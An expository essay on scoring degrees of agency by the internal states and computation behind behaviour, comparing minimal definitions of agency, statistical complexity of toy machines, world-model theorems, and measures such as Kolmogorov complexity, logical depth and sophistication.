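# Measuring degrees of agency by the internal states behind behaviour

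## Behaviour, internal states and what a score of agency is meant to measure

Agency is the capacity to act on one's surroundings rather than merely be affected by them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which systems have agency, and they often treat it as something a system either has or lacks. Some researchers instead propose to measure it by degree, scoring a system by the complexity of the internal states or computation behind its behaviour, so that a thermostat scores low and an animal scores high.

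The thermostat is the usual test case. It registers the temperature of a room and switches on the heating when the room gets too cold, so it acts on its surroundings. Under some definitions that is enough for agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions approaches in artificial intelligence that extend agency to thermostats and place systems with a simple internal model of the world one step higher. Yet few people would call a thermostat an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that a thermostat merely reacts, because it has no internal dynamics with which to evaluate alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores seven illustrative systems and similarly finds that the thermostat, which has little more than a set point, fails the minimum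 for being an agent.

An internal state is anything inside a system, other than its present input, that affects what it does next. Many household thermostats have one. Suppose the heating goes on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, whether the heating runs depends on which of those limits the room last reached, so the device has to store that fact. An objection to counting such a thermostat as an agent must therefore be that it has too little internal state, or the wrong kind, rather than none.

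Other tests for agency put less weight on internal states. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent because it would go on switching as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known of the change. *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally short descriptions of it. The same test strongly favours describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, although the network only reacts to the position on the board, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Anyone who holds that agency lies in internal states has to explain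 that result or reject it.

### Agency and its neighbours

In a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, because any two things that affect each other act on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* contrasts this with the usual narrow sense, in which agency means performing intentional actions, typically for reasons and because of beliefs, desires and intentions. Measures that cover everything from thermostats to animals need a sense between these two. Pacherie's *Agency* (2026) observes that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

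Behaviour is one of four neighbouring ideas that are easy to confuse with agency. From here on, it means the relation between a system's inputs over time and its outputs. Kagan and colleagues treat agency as a capacity and behaviour as its manifestation. In their poker example, the best player at the table may lose through bad luck, but the loss does not make that player's decisions any worse. A system's capacity includes what it would have done with other cards, which a record of one game may not reveal.

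Intelligence is harder to separate from agency, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) say in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the relation between the two is not yet well understood. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) propose that agency is the capacity to act on predictions. Intelligence also requires, on their account, that a system learn from its interactions, monitor whether that learning still works, and change what it observes and does when it doesn't. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence, whereas most people would more readily grant them intelligence than agency.

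Philosophers of action usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government, a refined kind of agency that adds something an animal acting on impulse might lack. In theoretical biology, the word means that a system produces and maintains itself, as a bacterium does, which is one part of agency.

Consciousness is also a separate matter. People with type I blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and no awareness of seeing, yet they respond to visual information. Kagan and colleagues suggest that these responses are too complex to be reflexes but may still fall short of agency; the patients report no sense of being the agent. The example shows that complex behaviour can occur without awareness, but not that agency can. A bacterium is a better candidate for agency without awareness, because it counts as an agent under the best-known minimal definition whether or not it feels anything.

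### The minimal definition of 2009

That definition comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which sets three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

The system must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. A living cell meets this condition because it builds and repairs its own membrane, but gas in a container does not, because the container holds it together.

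Agency also requires an asymmetry of interaction, meaning that the system must be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this asymmetry by measures of statistical influence, such as mutual information. They decided against it because a person who falls off a cliff and a person who dives from it differ physically only for a split second, after which gravity and air dominate both descents. They therefore require only that the system sometimes alter the conditions of its interaction, as the diver does by jumping.

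The remaining condition is that the activity must be subject to a norm, a standard that the system itself generates and that the activity can fail to meet. Planets do not meet this condition because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's own body but serve no norm, so they are not actions. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, since its metabolism regulates the swimming and depends on the result.

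Together, the three conditions define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. An organisation is autonomous if it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and any of them would run down in isolation. Agency is also relative to a particular interaction. A cell may be an agent when it pumps ions, but not when water seeps through its membrane by passive osmosis.

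A thermostat does badly by this standard. Its maker determined its boundary, its owner chose the set point, and nothing in it falls apart if the room stays cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems in general do not reach even minimal agency on this view, although Barandiaran and colleagues allow for forms of agency without a metabolism.

The definition only partly helps anyone who wants to score internal states. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that all three conditions require looking inside the system, and they think that attributing agency from behaviour alone is much less well grounded than studying the mechanism. But complexity is not one of their conditions, so a simple cell qualifies as an agent while a supercomputer that does nothing to keep itself going does not. Norms are also the hardest part to express mathematically. *Formal approaches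 to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) formally defines entities, actions and perceptions but leaves the pursuit of goals aside. Its measure picks out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, and Biehl notes that soap bubbles have this property without being agents.

The definition is binary, although Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can be present more strongly or more weakly, and Abel and colleagues, who restate the definition in four parts, see room for a graded version. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) ties the degree of agency to internal structure. In this account, an agent needs several degrees of freedom and a specific interaction among them, and a more structured interaction makes a more complex agent. Even a single electron could in principle qualify if it could categorise its environment by its position and spin, so readers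 who reject that result would need a stricter condition for agency than structure.

Deciding which states are inside a system first requires a boundary. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference, meaning a choice of boundary, causal variables, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. In one of their examples, a learning program runs on a neural network, and the agent's boundary could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then depend on the observer's perspective and could no longer be an objective feature of the system. They may be right about agency, but a count of internal states still changes when the boundary moves, so whoever publishes a score has to state where the boundary lies.

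### Required states and actual states

Throughout the subject, it is ambiguous whether a score of agency is meant to measure behaviour alone or also the internal states behind it. For example, two thermostats could switch the heating at exactly the same moments in any weather but work very differently. One is a metal strip that bends with the temperature and closes a contact. The other contains a computer that simulates the air currents in the room, consults ten years of stored readings, and then closes the contact whenever the strip would have closed it. They should get the same score if only behaviour counts, but could get different scores if internal states count too.

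Two systems that behave identically but differ internally should get the same score if the score rates *required states*, the fewest internal states with which any system could produce the behaviour. They should not if it rates *actual states*, the internal states and mechanisms that a particular system has, which may exceed the required ones by any amount.

A score based on the states a behaviour requires is in effect a property of that behaviour. An investigator can estimate it from inputs and outputs without examining the system's internals, and a manufacturer cannot inflate it by adding parts that don't affect the behaviour. It is also mathematically tidy. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) builds on the result that grouping together all the pasts that lead to the same expectations about the future produces states that predict as well as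 any others could. These states also store the least information of any set that predicts equally well.

However, such a score cannot distinguish a mimic from the original. This worries Kagan and colleagues, who want to know which mechanism produced the behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce similar performance. The extreme case is a lookup table, which merely lists an answer for every possible history of inputs. A score of actual states can reflect such differences, but it requires access to the mechanism and a reason not to give the second thermostat a high mark for machinery that makes no difference to the heating.

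The choice follows an older division in the philosophy of mind. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is right to attribute beliefs, desires and agency to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. Realists hold that this is right only if the system has the appropriate kind of internal states. Realists therefore have strong reason to look beyond required states, while instrumentalists have little.

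### Information in bits

Most of the measures use a few quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads two times in three has less, about 0.918 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Entropies of independent variables add, so 20 fair coins have 20 bits.

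*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and announces the result. If the friend is always right, the announcement and the coin share 1 bit. If the friend errs at random one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the friend announces the toss of some other coin, the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show which variable influenced the other.

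*Conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | Z), is the mutual information between X and Y when a third variable Z is already known. It can be larger or smaller than the unconditional mutual information, I(X; Y). If someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they match, the card alone gives no information about the first coin, so the mutual information between the card and the first coin is 0. But anyone who has seen the second coin can work out the first from the card, so the mutual information conditional on the second coin is 1 bit. The conditional value is smaller when two people watch the same fair coin toss and each write down the result. Their notes share 1 bit, but someone who saw the toss learns nothing about one note from reading the other, so the mutual information conditional on the toss is 0.

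Hafez and colleagues use these quantities to build a test of agency with three conditions. Let S be the state on which a system acts, A its action and S′ the state that results. First, the system must have a choice, so S must not fix the action, or H(A | S) > 0. Second, the action must have an effect beyond what can be predicted from S, or I(A; S′ | S) > 0. Third, the uncertainty about the outcome given the state and action, H(S′ | S, A), must differ from the uncertainty about the state and action given the outcome, H(S, A | S′). In their simulations, this difference was close to zero for a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and averaged −0.56 for trained programs that control a simulated running animal.

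The asymmetry is less informative than it looks. By the definitions, the difference equals H(S′) − H(S, A). Once a system has settled down, so that S and S′ have the same entropy, this is −H(A | S), the negative of the amount of choice. A heater that a coin toss switches on and off would then meet all three conditions. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would meet none of them, because the position fixes the move, leaving no choice, and the move adds no information about the outcome beyond what the position gives. Hafez and colleagues also compute everything from a stream of observations, actions and outcomes, without access to the program's internals, so their test is a test of behaviour even though they describe S as the agent's internal state.

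### Four toy machines

Real animals and programs are too complicated for us to calculate every measure by hand, so we use four very small machines for comparison. At each step, each machine receives one bit and outputs one bit. The input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of all earlier input bits.

| Machine | Output at step t | What a simple version carries into step t | Mutual information between latest input and output |
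| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | the input of step t | nothing | 1 bit |
| Parity machine | 1 if the number of ones so far, the latest input included, is odd; otherwise 0 | whether the number of ones up to step t − 1 is odd | 0 |
| Delay line | the input of step t − 20 | the inputs of the last 20 steps, in order | 0 |
| Coin flipper | the result of a fresh toss of a fair coin | nothing | 0 |

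Some scores change if the timing shifts by a step, so the convention must be fixed. The state at step t reflects the inputs up to step t − 1. The input at step t then arrives, and the output at step t may depend on both that state and that input. Barnett and Crutchfield use the same convention, and their example channels include close relatives of all four machines: the Identity Channel, the Feedback XOR Channel, a single-step Delay Channel and the All-is-Fair Channel. The parity machine starts from a count of zero, and the delay line starts full of zeros. The coin flipper's coin is inside the machine, but no toss is carried over to the next step, so the coin counts as noise rather than as part of the machine's state.

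The last column holds from the second step on. At the first step, the parity machine has only one input to count, so its output is a copy of that input. The copier scores 1 bit because its output reveals its latest input. The parity machine scores 0, even though every 1 that arrives reverses its output. Its output depends on both the latest input and the earlier count, so someone who doesn't know the count can infer nothing about the input. The card revealed nothing about the first coin for the same reason. The delay line and the coin flipper also score 0, since the delay line outputs each input intact but 20 steps later, and the coin flipper's output never depends on its input.

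## Counting the internal states a behaviour requires

One way to score agency is to measure how much information is held in the internal states that a system's behaviour requires. As the two thermostats showed, an investigator can calculate this score from behaviour alone, and useless parts do not raise it.

The score is also objective. Two investigators who know everything about a system's inputs and outputs must get the same number, whatever they think about goals or consciousness. They can score a cell, a robot and a program whose code is secret in the same way.

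People who deny that a thermostat is an agent often mean that its surroundings control it from moment to moment. The number of internal states a system needs is a rough guide to how far this is true of it. If it needs none, its present input determines what it does, apart from chance, whereas a system that needs many may respond to the same input in many ways, depending on what has happened to it before.

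### Grouping pasts into causal states

The method comes from computational mechanics, a theory of structure in physical processes. James Crutchfield and Karl Young published its basic ideas in 1989. The original theory deals with a process that emits a sequence of symbols and has no inputs.

Imagine a list of every past that the process could have had. For each past, work out the probability of every possible future. Whenever two pasts give all futures the same probabilities, put them in the same group, since anyone trying to predict the process has no reason to tell them apart. Each group is a *causal state*. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving from one to another, make up the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine) of the process. The entropy of the causal states is its *statistical complexity*:

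C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of its time that the process spends in state s, and the sum runs over all the states.

A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. The process spends half its time in each, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit. When a biased coin is tossed repeatedly, the probabilities of future tosses are the same whatever the past, so there is only one causal state. The statistical complexity is therefore 0 bits, however hard the tosses are to predict. For this reason, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat structure and randomness as separate quantities. They contrast their measure with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, which is highest for random sequences.

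A harder example is Barnett and Crutchfield's Even Process, in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer must know whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. A run can be of any length, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough. Yet the process has only two causal states. It spends two thirds of its time in one of them, so the entropy of the state distribution is about 0.918 bits. A behaviour can therefore depend on the distant past and still require little internal state.

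Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the smallest set of states that predicts perfectly, and that this set is unique. Uniqueness matters for a score of agency because otherwise two investigators could find equally small machines with different structures and disagree about which was right. The proofs assume that symbols and time steps are discrete and that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. They think several of their assumptions can be relaxed without much damage. Still, the behaviour of an animal that learns throughout its life is not stationary, so a score at one age may not hold at another.

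For systems with hidden randomness, statistical complexity can exceed the smallest amount of information the behaviour requires. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) equates predicting a process with reproducing it, and so defines statistical complexity as the least information needed to reproduce the process. That is right only for machines in which the current state and the next symbol together fix the next state. Consider a machine with two states, A and B, that tosses a hidden coin at each step to decide whether to stay or switch. It outputs 0 when it switches from B to A and 1 in every other case. The machine stores 1 bit. An observer, however, cannot see it switch from A to B, and the chance that it is in B rises with every 1 since the last 0. After n of them, the chance is n/(n + 1). The observer therefore has to count the 1s, which gives infinitely many causal states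 and a statistical complexity of about 2.7 bits.

### Systems with inputs

Barnett and Crutchfield extended the method to systems that respond to their surroundings. A past now consists of all previous inputs and outputs. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if, for every possible sequence of future inputs, they give the future outputs the same probabilities. The resulting model is an *ε-transducer*.

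The scores of the four toy machines follow directly from this definition.

The copier's output depends only on its current input, so all its pasts form one causal state and it scores 0 bits. The coin flipper also scores 0 bits because each toss is independent of the earlier ones.

For the parity machine, all that matters about the past is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so it has two causal states. With random inputs, the machine spends half its time in each, which gives it a score of 1 bit.

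The delay line has to hold the last 20 inputs. If two pasts differ in any of these, their outputs will differ within the next 20 steps, so they cannot share a state. Inputs from further back have already come out and no longer matter. There are 2²⁰ possible strings of 20 bits, all equally likely, so the delay line scores 20 bits.

| Machine | Causal states | Complexity with random inputs | Complexity when every input is 1 |
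| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flipper | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Parity machine | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Delay line | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 0 bits |

Hidden randomness could not reduce the number of states the parity machine or the delay line needs. Their outputs are deterministic, so two pasts that require different outputs can never share a state. A household thermostat with separate on and off temperatures has two causal states, like the parity machine, so it scores at most 1 bit.

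The last column shows that the score depends on the inputs as well as the machine. If every input is 1, the delay line always holds the same 20 ones, while the parity machine keeps alternating between odd and even, so their ranking reverses. Barnett and Crutchfield give a similar example with a machine that outputs 1 only if its last two inputs were both 0. It scores 1 bit when its inputs come from a fair coin and 0 bits when they are all 1. They take the highest score that any input process could produce to get a single number for each machine. The delay line then scores 20 bits again, but a system's score may depend on inputs it will never receive.

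In practice, investigators have only a finite record of behaviour. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) identifies the lack of any general-purpose way to construct an ε-machine as the method's main drawback. One difficulty is that a finite record cannot rule out a longer memory that has not yet affected the output. The delay line starts full of zeros, so its first 20 outputs are all 0 whatever the inputs are, and an investigator who stopped there would give it a score of 0. The required states can therefore be computed exactly from a complete description of the behaviour, but only approximately from data.

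### Does good control require a model?

Statistical complexity measures how much information a system must store, but that information may be of no use to the system. Several theorems instead assume that a system succeeds at a task and derive what it must contain. If success at demanding tasks always required rich internal states, we would have a much better reason to treat those states as a sign of agency.

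The best-known theorem of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified version of the system it regulates.

Their proof does not establish this. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, read Conant and Ashby as showing only that a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must, under several strong assumptions, respond to each situation in a fixed way. A device that does the same thing in every situation meets that condition with only one internal state, so the theorem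 sets no useful minimum on the number of states.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that applies to every good regulator. They describe an agent by its internal state x, which determines its action and changes with each sensory input. The environment has a state y, which changes with each action and determines the next sensory input. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of x and y, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset R that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

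Given such a set, the observer can attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Suppose R pairs "heating on" with temperatures from 19 to 21 degrees. A thermostat whose heating is on then "believes" that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently, because the system never leaves R. If a belief was true before the agent acted and received a new sensory input, the agent's next state corresponds to a belief that includes everything still possible.

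The theorem assumes discrete time and no randomness, but the agent doesn't have to observe its environment fully. The model can be trivial, which is a weakness if the theorem is used for scoring. Good regulation guarantees that an interpretation exists, but not that the regulator stores anything. Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which has a single state and does its job by being there. An observer can still attribute to it a belief about its environment, though one that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, because the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the set R.

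### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring the agent to be able to pursue many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to respond to how likely each plan is to succeed.

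They defined a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They proved that anyone who can see how a sufficiently capable agent acts when given different goals can work out these probabilities.

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose the agent will repeatedly go to state s and take action a, say 100 times. An investigator gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start by moving left and succeed if s′ follows at most r times, or start by moving right and succeed if s′ follows more than r times. The agent can affect the result only through this opening move, so a good agent chooses the move more likely to succeed. The investigator repeats the test with increasing values of r. The value at which the agent changes its opening move is roughly the number of times it "expects" s′ to follow,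 and dividing that by 100 gives the probability. The investigator can do the same for every combination of s, a and s′.

The error in this estimate has a guaranteed limit. If P is the true probability, n the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

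If P is one half and the agent is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to succeed on every goal with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. Agents that handle longer sequences of sub-goals, or fail less often, must contain more accurate models.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. These results are encouraging for the method, though the environment was tiny.

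The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state fully and acts without randomness. The requirement of long-term goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not contain a world model. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but an observer cannot tell from its choice how likely that action is to work.

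*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of these assumptions. Cifuentes showed that agents acting partly at random must also contain a world model, provided they are more than half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. An agent only half as good could choose between the two opening moves at random every time, so its choice would reveal nothing. He also extended the result to agents that cannot fully observe their environment.

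The second extension makes the theorem look less like a result about understanding. Cifuentes notes that after the opening move, an agent can achieve these goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. It can also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the environment, an optimal agent need not know the environment at all. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

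These qualifications matter more because researchers use "world model" for many different things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. The doorstop has a world model in the sense used by Virgo and colleagues, because an observer can attribute one to it, but not in the sense used by Richens and colleagues, because its behaviour reveals nothing about how the world works.

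A capable agent need not have a high statistical complexity. Statistical complexity measures how much information about its past a system must store, but a world model can be built into fixed wiring that doesn't depend on the past. In the bets above, the agent sees the state of the environment and receives the goal as an input, so it needs to store only whether it has made its opening move. This takes at most 1 bit, even though the agent's choices reveal a whole table of probabilities. The theorem therefore supports the idea that competence requires internal structure, but it gives little support to counting causal states.

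### The delay line and the parity machine

The most serious objection to the count is that it ranks the toy machines in the wrong order. The parity machine combines every input with the earlier ones, and each 1 changes how it responds from then on. The delay line passes its inputs along unchanged, yet it scores 20 times as high, and with a delay of 1,000 steps it would score 1,000 bits.

An optical fibre raises the same problem. Light takes about 100 microseconds to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre, so a fibre that carries 10 billion bits per second holds about a million bits at any moment. With random traffic, its statistical complexity would be about a million bits. A longer fibre would have a higher statistical complexity, but nobody thinks it would be more of an agent. The amount of memory therefore cannot be a measure of agency, though memory may be part of it.

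A defender could answer that neither machine is an agent, so their ranking doesn't matter. The count would then apply only to systems that had already passed some other test, such as the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. This would exclude the cable, but the same problem would arise among the systems that pass. If two animals differed only in that one of them repeated every sound an hour after hearing it, the count would rank that animal far higher.

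Another possible reply is to look at what a machine does with its memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield mention a proposal by John Rhodes and Chrystopher Nehaniv to measure the complexity of a biological structure by describing it as an automaton, breaking the automaton into simple components and counting the groups among them. A group here is a set of operations that can all be undone. In the parity machine, an input of 1 swaps the two states and another 1 swaps them back, so the machine contains a group. The delay line contains none, because any 20 inputs overwrite everything it held. The parity machine would therefore score 1 and the delay line 0, and this ordering would meet the objection. However, a lamp with a pull cord is also a parity machine, since each pull reverses its state. The lamp would outrank the optical fibre, though it is hardly a better candidate for agency.

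A defender could also count only the stored information that helps the system. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) treat a cognitive agent as a system that builds an ε-machine of its environment to predict it, although their agent so far only observes and does not act. The toy machines' environment is a sequence of fair coin tosses, whose ε-machine has one state and a complexity of 0 bits. Nothing the delay line stores helps predict the next input, so its useful memory is 0. The parity machine's is also 0, so this reply removes the wrong ranking but does not produce the right one. The count also loses some of the objectivity that made it attractive, because someone has to decide what the information should be useful for.

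The remaining option is to concede the point and treat statistical complexity as an upper limit. If a system scores 1 bit, knowing its whole past removes, on average, at most 1 bit of uncertainty about how it will respond to future inputs. A system that scores 20 bits might not do anything interesting with what it stores. The count is a sound limit on how much the past can matter, but it limits agency only if agency consists in responding to the past. AlphaGo's policy network is a difficult case for that view. It responds only to the position on the board, so it has a single causal state and scores 0 bits, the same as the copier. Anyone who regards the network as more of an agent than the copier needs a measure that also accounts for the computation between input and output.

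## Measuring the length and depth of the computation

One could measure a system's agency by how much computation it takes to get from input to output. The idea is appealing because planning a route takes far more computation than a reflex, and people tend to see more agency in the planner. But "more computation" can mean a longer set of instructions or a longer running time, and these can differ enormously.

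Mathematicians have defined measures of computational length and depth for strings of bits. An investigator can write any finite record of behaviour as a string of bits and then score it.

### Three strings of a million bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of program p, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The choice of U matters little for long strings, because any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code.

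Consider three strings, each a million bits long. One is all zeros. Another records a million tosses of a fair coin. The last comes from Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all follow the same simple rule. At every step, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. Only one cell holds a 1 at the start, and the string lists that cell's values over a million steps. They look as irregular as coin tosses.

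A program of about 100 bits can print the zeros, and one of a few hundred bits can run Rule 30. The shortest program that prints the coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string itself, because fewer than one in 1,000 strings of this length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

Kolmogorov complexity therefore ranks the coin tosses far above the other two strings. Aaronson recounts in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that Andrey Kolmogorov himself saw this problem in the 1970s. A random string has nearly the highest possible complexity but is among the least interesting strings. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces this to K(x) adding the bits that describe structure to the bits that describe randomness. As a measure of agency, K(x) would give someone who decided everything by tossing coins a higher score than someone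 who acted for reasons.

Kolmogorov had also noticed that some simple objects have short programs that take absurdly long to run. According to Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, he planned to study them but published nothing more on the subject. The physicist Charles Bennett took up the idea in the 1980s and called it *logical depth*. He first considered using the running time of the shortest program. The difficulty, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains, is that a slow program may be only a few bits shorter than a fast one that simply prints the string. The usual definition therefore allows a margin of c bits:

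depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }

The margin works like a significance level in statistics. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett treats a program as a hypothesis about how the string arose, and every bit beyond the length of the shortest program for that string as an ad hoc assumption. A string is deep if every program that produces it quickly needs many ad hoc assumptions.

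The zeros are shallow because their short program is also fast, taking about a million steps. The coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest programs for them contain the string and print it. For the Rule 30 string, a program that contains the string and prints it is nearly a million bits longer than the shortest program, so the margin excludes it. The short program updates about 500 billion cells. If no program of similar length is much faster, this string is about 500,000 times as deep as the others.

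It is hard to prove that no such program exists. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett uses the second million digits of pi as an example and warns that their depth is unproven. He proves that deep strings exist by describing a short program that simulates all computations up to an enormous time limit and prints a string that they are very unlikely to produce. However, this program would need far more time and memory than any physical computer could have.

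### Separating structure from noise

*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel introduced with Henri Atlan, is the length of the structured part of a description. It splits the description of x into a program p, which captures the pattern, and data d, which supplies everything else:

soph(x) = min { |p| : U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The program must also produce an output for every possible d. Otherwise, a general-purpose interpreter could count as the pattern, and the whole real program could count as data.

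For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten take about 469,000 bits to describe. Nearly all of those bits record which tosses came up tails. The only pattern is that about nine tosses in ten are heads, which takes perhaps 100 bits to describe. Tosses of a fair coin have even less pattern to describe.

| String of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
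| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | about 100 bits | about 1 million steps | at most about 100 bits |
| Fair coin tosses | about 1 million bits | about 1 million steps | at most about 100 bits |
| Rule 30 | a few hundred bits | about 500 billion steps, if there is no shortcut | at most a few hundred bits |

Sophistication leaves out the noise that Kolmogorov complexity includes, but it is still measured in bits of description. Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* says that sophistication captures the amount of planning that went into a string, while depth captures how "evolved" the string is. Planning sounds much closer to agency than program length does.

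Unfortunately, almost every string we are likely to meet has low sophistication. If a simple law and a series of random events together produce a long record, the law can serve as p and the random events as d, so the record's sophistication is almost certainly no greater than the length of the law. This applies to records of animals as well if the laws of physics and the state of the early universe have a short description. Strings with nearly the highest possible sophistication exist, but they encode answers to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. In *Information is sophistication*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, Scott Aaronson suggests that theorists should exclude programs too slow to be useful. This might raise the sophistication of ordinary strings, but he says the theory is not yet well developed.

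*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) proves that depth and sophistication nearly coincide if one replaces each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. On this scale, a million steps and 500 billion steps hardly differ, because very short programs can run for much longer than either. To distinguish the Rule 30 string from the zeros, an investigator therefore has to measure depth in steps.

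Both measures are also sensitive to the margin c. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues found strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the margin grows slightly. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) shows that adding a single bit to the margin can reduce depth by an amount that no computable function bounds. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) suspect in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that nobody can measure sophistication objectively.

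### Estimates from compression

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth for every string, because doing so would require solving the halting problem. Investigators can estimate a record's Kolmogorov complexity by compressing it and measuring the size of the compressed file. The file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the record, so their combined length is an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. In *Information is complexity*, another article in Plus, Aaronson recommends using compression programs such as gzip to get a crude approximation.

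Gzip uses a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv developed in the 1970s. One version of Lempel-Ziv cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest that has not appeared before. It cuts 0010111010 into the five phrases 0, 01, 011, 1 and 010. A string with many repetitions has few phrases for its length. A million zeros have about 1,400 phrases, while a million coin tosses have more than 50,000.

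The Rule 30 string would have about as many phrases as the coin tosses, because the method detects repeated phrases and not the rule that generated the string. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the estimate is therefore high for noise, but it is also high for some structured strings. In particular, it cannot distinguish a deep string from a random one.

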